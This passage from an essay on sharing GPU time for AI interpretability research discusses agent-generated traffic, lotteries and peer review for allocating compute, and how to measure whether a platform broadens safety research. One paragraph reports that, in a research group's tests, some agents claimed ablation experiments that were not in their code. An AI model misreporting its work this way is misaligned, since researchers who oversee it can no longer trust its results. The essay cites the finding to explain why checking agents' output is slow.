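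The agents needed only about 5 to 21 requests per investigation. The whole study, with three attempts at every task, totals 600 investigations and roughly 4,900 requests. That is about a week of traffic at the European pilot's peak, but each request involved only a small model and at most 64 texts.

Agents could generate far more traffic if people left them running. COAI Research's *agentic interp* offers a loop in which an agent writes and runs experiments overnight. Orchestra Research's *nnsight-remote-interpretability* is a set of instructions for agents on using NNsight and, optionally, NDIF for models of 70 billion parameters or more. There seem to be no published figures on how much of NDIF's traffic comes from agents.

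An agent that sends one short experiment every ten seconds for eight hours makes 2,880 requests, about four times as many as the European pilot received on its busiest day. At the ideal speed above, those requests would use only about a minute of GPU time on Llama 405B. Agents would cause delays if they asked for different models. If the node takes three minutes to load a model, and two agents take turns asking for Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1, the node would spend most of the night loading weights. A platform that limits only the number of requests would restrict the first agent and could miss the two that cause the delays.

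People may run short of time to check results before they run short of GPUs. Chenhao Tan says in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. In his group's tests, some agents reported ablations (experiments that disable part of a model) that were not in their code. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's apparent agreement with human explanations can hide problems in how researchers evaluate it.

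Checking is slow even in a carefully organised study. Wang and colleagues had three systems try to reproduce claims from 16 papers, and three experts scored every attempt, for a total of 144 assessments. The experts gave Mechanist, one of the three systems, between 83 and 92% on four aspects of reliability, but only 67% for the papers on safety. If agents are less reliable on safety questions in general, their safety results will need more checking than their other results. A platform that measured success by the number of completed experiments would then favour the subjects that agents already handle well.

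So far, agents seem to work mostly on the same small models that human researchers use. Mechanist studied belief in the Pythia and OLMo models because their developers release checkpoints from throughout training, and Tan and colleagues chose a Gemma model that already had published autoencoders. Some agents may not need access to a model's internals. Barez and colleagues note that agents can investigate a model through its behaviour alone, and that one recent kind of tool for reading activations gave agents no clear advantage.

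### Which lessons carry over?

The findings on what telescope reviewers prefer matter little for a patching sweep that takes fewer resources to run than to review. They are still relevant when a group wants the node for several days or requests a model that nobody else is using, because granting the request leaves less capacity for other researchers. They apply most directly to closed models, because a researcher who is refused access has no other copy to study.

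Supercomputers are a closer comparison for everyday use, since their users also compete for GPUs and memory. A queue that favours short jobs should have much the same effect on both. But supercomputing centres usually charge a group for every hour it occupies a GPU. If ten people share a loaded model for an hour, charging each of them for the full hour would bill the same GPU time ten times and discourage small experiments, which use little compute when people share a model.

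The Landsat study may be the best guide to who would benefit from free access, because price kept scientists from using satellite images much as it keeps researchers from renting a copy of Llama 405B. If free access to large models has the same effect as cheaper images, much of the new work should come from lower-ranked universities and poorer countries. NDIF requires an American affiliation or collaborator, which could exclude many of the researchers who would do that work.

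## How could a platform broaden safety research and test whether it had?

Imagine a public platform with ten servers, each the size of NDIF's H200 node. Its operator wants researchers to take up safety questions that now get little attention, and wants to find out later whether the rules made any difference. The operator could divide the time like this:

| Part | Share of GPU time | Who gets it |
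|---|---|---|
| Open use | 40% (four servers) | Anyone with an account, up to a published monthly limit, without review |
| Large projects | 30% (three servers) | Thirty projects a year, chosen in two rounds of anonymous review with a draw for the middle group |
| Unfamiliar safety work | 20% (two servers) | Sound safety projects unlike those the platform usually runs, chosen by a draw |
| Requested models | 10% (one server) | Users who need a model that the other servers don't hold |

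No study supports these exact percentages. The operator should treat them as a first guess, keep them fixed for two years so that researchers can plan, and then revise them.

### The four parts and their costs

The open-use servers supply about 35,000 server-hours a year. If 1,000 users could each take two hours a month, they would use at most 24,000 of those hours. Two hours is enough for about 13 patching sweeps of 1,260 runs each on Llama 405B, even if the software runs at a twentieth of the ideal speed. Running a request that small costs less than reviewing it. The best evidence for open access is the growth in research by newcomers after Landsat images became cheaper. But nobody checks these experiments in advance, some will be badly designed, and people with several accounts can take more than their share.

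The three servers for large projects supply about 26,000 hours, enough to give each of the thirty projects a server to itself for roughly 36 days. In that time, a project could train autoencoders on twelve layers of Llama 405B. Applicants would review one another's proposals, a system called distributed review, without seeing names, as they do at ALMA. The UK Metascience Unit, a small team that spans the British government and its main research funder, has tried distributed review on grants. Its *A year in metascience* (2025) reports that decisions came about three months sooner than usual, which matters when leading models change several times a year. Agreement among reviewers rose from 0.4 with three reviewers per proposal to 0.7 with nine, on a scale that ends at 1. Using nine reviewers per proposal would therefore make the results less arbitrary, but it would require every applicant to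 write nine reviews.

The two servers for unfamiliar work are the least certain part of the scheme. To qualify, applicants would have to name a decision about an AI system that their result could change. The platform would also have to confirm from its records that fewer than one in twenty recent projects had asked a similar question or used a similar method. Two reviewers would check only that the experiment could work, and a lottery would then choose among the proposals that passed. One reason for reserving these servers is that grant reviewers may mark down novel proposals, though the evidence for this is inconclusive. More of these projects will probably fail, and some applicants will exaggerate how unusual their work is.

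The last server is meant to keep one popular model from crowding out the others. Each research group would name one model and say what it would study on it, and the operator would give each model weeks in proportion to the number of groups that asked for it. If 10 of 40 groups want DeepSeek-R1, the server hosts it for 13 weeks of the year. This would provide the more varied models that participants in the European pilot asked for. But some groups would wait months for their turn, and one server is too small for Kimi K3, so the operator would have to borrow a second server from another part of the scheme to offer it.

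### Drawing lots for the middle group

In a partial lottery, reviewers accept the best proposals and reject the worst, and a random draw decides among those in between. Suppose the platform receives 100 large proposals for 15 places. It accepts the top 7, enters the next 24 in a draw for the remaining 8 places, and rejects the other 69. Each proposal in the draw has a chance of

8 / 24 = 1/3

The usual argument for a draw is that reviewers can't reliably tell the middle proposals apart. Carpenter and Corvillón found that two ALMA reviewers who had read the same pair of proposals agreed on their order only slightly more often than chance would predict. Tremblay, an astronomer who sat on one of JWST's first panels, gives an example in *The JWST Cycle 1 TAC was great, or randomize middle-ranked proposals*. The five proposals just above his panel's cut-off and the five just below it had average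 grades between 2.25 and 2.72, and the two closest to the cut-off were only 0.10 apart. He admits that he wrote this after JWST had rejected nine proposals from his own group.

A draw can change which subjects go ahead. Suppose six proposals on hidden goals rank between 16th and 31st. If the platform took the top 15, it would reject all six. In the draw, two of them succeed on average, and the chance that all six lose is about 6%. However, the eight proposals ranked 8th to 15th would all have been accepted without the draw, and on average more than five of them lose their places.

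The operator can calculate how many proposals belong in the middle group. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, estimate each proposal's rank with a range of uncertainty, and enter a proposal in the draw if its range overlaps the provisional cut-off. If the reviewers agree closely, the ranges are narrow and few proposals enter.

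Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, object that the usual design replaces one arbitrary line with two. In the example, moving from 32nd place to 31st raises a proposal's chance from zero to one in three, and moving from 8th to 7th raises it from one in three to certainty. Using real reviews from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, they found that a one-point change in a single review could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points. They would make the chance rise steadily with the average score:

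chance = w × score + b, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The operator chooses w, which sets how steeply the chance rises, then picks b so that the chances add up to the number of places. If the scores in the example were evenly spaced, one version of this rule would still accept the top 7. The 8th proposal would have a 94% chance, the 9th 88%, and so on down to 6% for the 23rd. Moving up one rank would add only about 6 percentage points. The operator would have to explain sixteen different odds to applicants instead of one, which seems a minor drawback.

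### What happened when funders tried it

The Volkswagen Foundation tested a lottery in Experiment!, a German programme for risky research ideas. From 2017, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and the foundation then drew the same number from all the eligible ones. *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, Knoke's article for the foundation, reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. Women's share of awards rose from one in six to one in four. The foundation attributes this to the draw helping early-career researchers, more of whom are women. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, from DORA, an initiative to improve research assessment, adds that more minority subjects received money. A platform would want this effect, but DORA doesn't give the number of subjects.

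The lottery at the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, seems to have changed who applied. Since 2022 the academy has checked applications for grants of up to £10,000 against a quality threshold and drawn the winners from the roughly 60% that pass. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. Because the two shares rose together, most of the increase among award holders probably came from the change in who applied.

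Other factors could have raised the number of applicants in those years. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) therefore used two of the academy's fellowship schemes as a comparison in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, and still found about 500 extra applicants a year. Records of the old scheme would not have included these people. This may be the most useful result from any of the trials for platform managers who worry about groups that never apply, although the published findings cover applicants' backgrounds and universities, not their research topics.

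More applicants also means more rejections. In 2025–26 the British Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If only the original 600 had applied, the same number of awards would have meant a success rate of about 41%.

Some funders hold the lottery before the review. A German foundation for innovation in higher education asked applicants for an outline of at most 1,500 characters, then chose 500 applicants at random to write full proposals (Times Higher Education, *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'*). Luebber, Krach and colleagues, in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, found that submissions from women rose by 10% and funded projects from women by 23%, and estimated that the process cost 68% less than ordinary review. An early lottery spares most applicants from writing a long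 proposal, but a platform that used one could eliminate its best safety project before anyone had read more than a short outline of it.

Telescope and synchrotron facilities have been slower than grant funders to try lotteries. The consultant Alison Hatt interviewed representatives of a dozen facilities for a study commissioned by an American synchrotron, and recommended using a lottery to choose among middle-ranked proposals. Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024) reported that facilities were considering the idea but had not adopted it, and none seems to have done so since. The evidence on lotteries therefore comes from grants, and applying it to GPU time is an inference.

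### The case against a draw

Reviewers' average scores contain some information that a random draw discards. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that the AI conference ICLR had rejected, and asked how it should have filled a few extra places. With 10% more places, the rejected papers with the best average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than rejected papers drawn at random. A draw limited to papers near the cut-off would presumably have lost less. Citations also favour subjects that many people already work on, so they are a poor measure of whether a neglected safety question deserved a chance.

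The same data bear on the "golden ticket", a popular alternative for unfamiliar work that lets one reviewer approve a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers such a vote since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Wang found that papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than a random draw, with a difference of −1.1 points and a 95% interval from −3.6 to 1.0. The ICLR reviewers had no tickets, however, and a reviewer with only one may use it more thoughtfully than they would give a high score. Average citations could also hide a few very successful papers. Still, the result is a reason to prefer a draw for the reserve until someone tests real tickets.

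Lotteries also give people a reason to enter more than once. If one team had five of the 24 proposals in the draw, its chance of winning at least one place would be about 90%. AI makes extra proposals easy to write, so the platform would need to limit each team to one entry. Tremblay, who supports a lottery, also worries that applicants who need only be "good enough" will ask for more time than they need. Staff can catch some of these requests by comparing the time requested with what the experiment requires.

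After running its own simulations and trials, the UK Metascience Unit judged the evidence too weak to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool. That seems right for grants in general, but a platform has an additional reason to use one. A lottery randomly splits the researchers in the draw into those who get access and those who don't, so the operator can compare what the two groups do next.

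### How to detect a change in the research agenda

Any test needs a list of projects classified by question and by model. Two people should classify each project separately, without knowing whether the platform accepted it, and the operator should publish the categories beforehand. Counting the topics is not enough. Suppose 100 projects cover ten topics. The count is ten whether every topic has ten projects or one topic has 91 and the others have one each. A more informative measure is

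effective number of topics = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of projects on topic i. It gives 10 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Its main weakness is that it depends on the categories. If someone splits "deception" into three topics, the agenda looks broader although nobody has changed what they study.

A shift in the mix of topics also may not be due to the platform, since a new model or an influential paper might have had the same effect. Like Thomas and colleagues, the operator could use a comparison group, such as interpretability researchers who don't use the platform. The two groups may have had different interests from the start, so the operator should compare how each group's topics change over time.

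The list should include research that didn't happen. The operator could publish refused proposals if the applicants agree, and survey every account holder once a year about what they would have run without the limits. The survey is the only method here that could find the thirty groups in the earlier example who never applied for time to look for hidden goals. But researchers with original ideas have good reason to keep them private. Describing an experiment also takes little effort, so the operator should give more weight to answers that come with prompts or working code.

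To find out whether access itself changes what people study, the operator can compare proposals just above the cut-off with those just below it, since the two sets should be about equally good. If the accepted groups later publish more safety research, access is the likely reason. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have used this approach to study how winning a grant affects later careers. Few proposals fall near the cut-off, though, and the result may not hold for the rest.

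The draw allows a cleaner comparison because only chance separates the 8 winners from the 16 losers. Some losers will rent GPUs and run their experiments anyway. Their work belongs in the comparison because the operator wants to know what the platform adds to what researchers would have done without it.

Randomising extra quota would involve many more people. The operator could raise the monthly limit from two hours to three and a half for a random half of the 1,000 open-use account holders, and the four servers could still handle the load. After six months, it would compare what the two halves had studied. This tests only the quota, so it can't show how reviewers or the model menu affect what people study. The comparison can also mislead if the extra jobs slow down everyone else, because the half without extra time would then be worse off than before the trial.

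Before changing any rule, the operator could run what Stafford and colleagues call a shadow experiment. Reviewers choose projects as usual, while a computer simulates thousands of lottery draws from the same proposals and records which topics would have won. This takes little work and affects no applicant. But the proposals come only from people who applied under the old rules, so a shadow experiment at the British Academy would have missed the 500 extra applicants.

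### How many researchers does a test need?

All these comparisons need far more people than a small platform has. Suppose the operator wants to know whether accepted applicants are more likely than refused ones to do safety research in the following year. With n₁ people in one group and n₂ in the other, the smallest gap that a test at the usual 5% significance level will detect 80% of the time is roughly

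gap ≈ 2.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the overall proportion who do safety research. The European pilot accepted 16 applicants and refused 13. If p is about one half, the detectable gap is

2.8 × √[0.25 × (1/16 + 1/13)] ≈ 0.52

or 52 percentage points. Even if 75% of the accepted researchers and only 25% of the refused ones had gone on to study safety, the test would have missed the difference about one time in four. The table gives the same calculation for the imagined platform.

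| Comparison | People or projects in each group | Smallest gap it would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Just above and just below the cut-off, one round | 5 and 5 | 89 points |
| Winners and losers of the draw, one round | 8 and 16 | 61 points |
| Winners and losers of the draw, ten rounds | 80 and 160 | 19 points |
| Extra quota for half of 400 users | 200 and 200 | 14 points |
| Extra quota for half of 1,000 users | 500 and 500 | 9 points |

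The formula is only approximate for the smallest groups, but a single round of the draw clearly can't settle anything. Ten rounds would take five years at two a year, and the result would be weaker if the same groups kept applying. A quota trial would need about 1,570 users in each half to detect a gap of 5 percentage points. It would need fewer for uncommon subjects. If only 10% of users would normally study hidden goals, a trial with 200 people in each half could detect a rise to 20%.

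The same arithmetic makes the Volkswagen result less reassuring. Experiment! funded 183 projects, some before the lottery began. Even if each group had 90 projects, a comparison could easily have missed a gap of less than 20 percentage points in the share that led to publications.

Stafford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about grants. They imagine a trial in which a large health funder sends some fundable applications to a lottery and others to its usual committees. To have a 90% chance of detecting a moderate improvement in patient benefit, the trial would need 264 funded projects. At a 20% success rate, the funder would need more than seven years to collect the required 1,320 applications. They recommend that funders run such trials together. NDIF and the European pilot could do this fairly easily, since they use the same software and could agree on one set of categories.

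The European pilot's published evaluation examined whether the platform worked. Heithoff and colleagues counted requests and errors and surveyed users, 83% of whom said they had at least partly integrated the platform into their research. They did not report what the thirteen refused applicants did instead. They plan to keep usage logs on a larger platform. If they introduce quotas there, they could start by randomly assigning one of two quotas to each user who agrees to take part. With 60 users, such a trial would detect only gaps of about 36 points or more, so it would be worth running mainly if NDIF ran the same trial and the two platforms combined their results.
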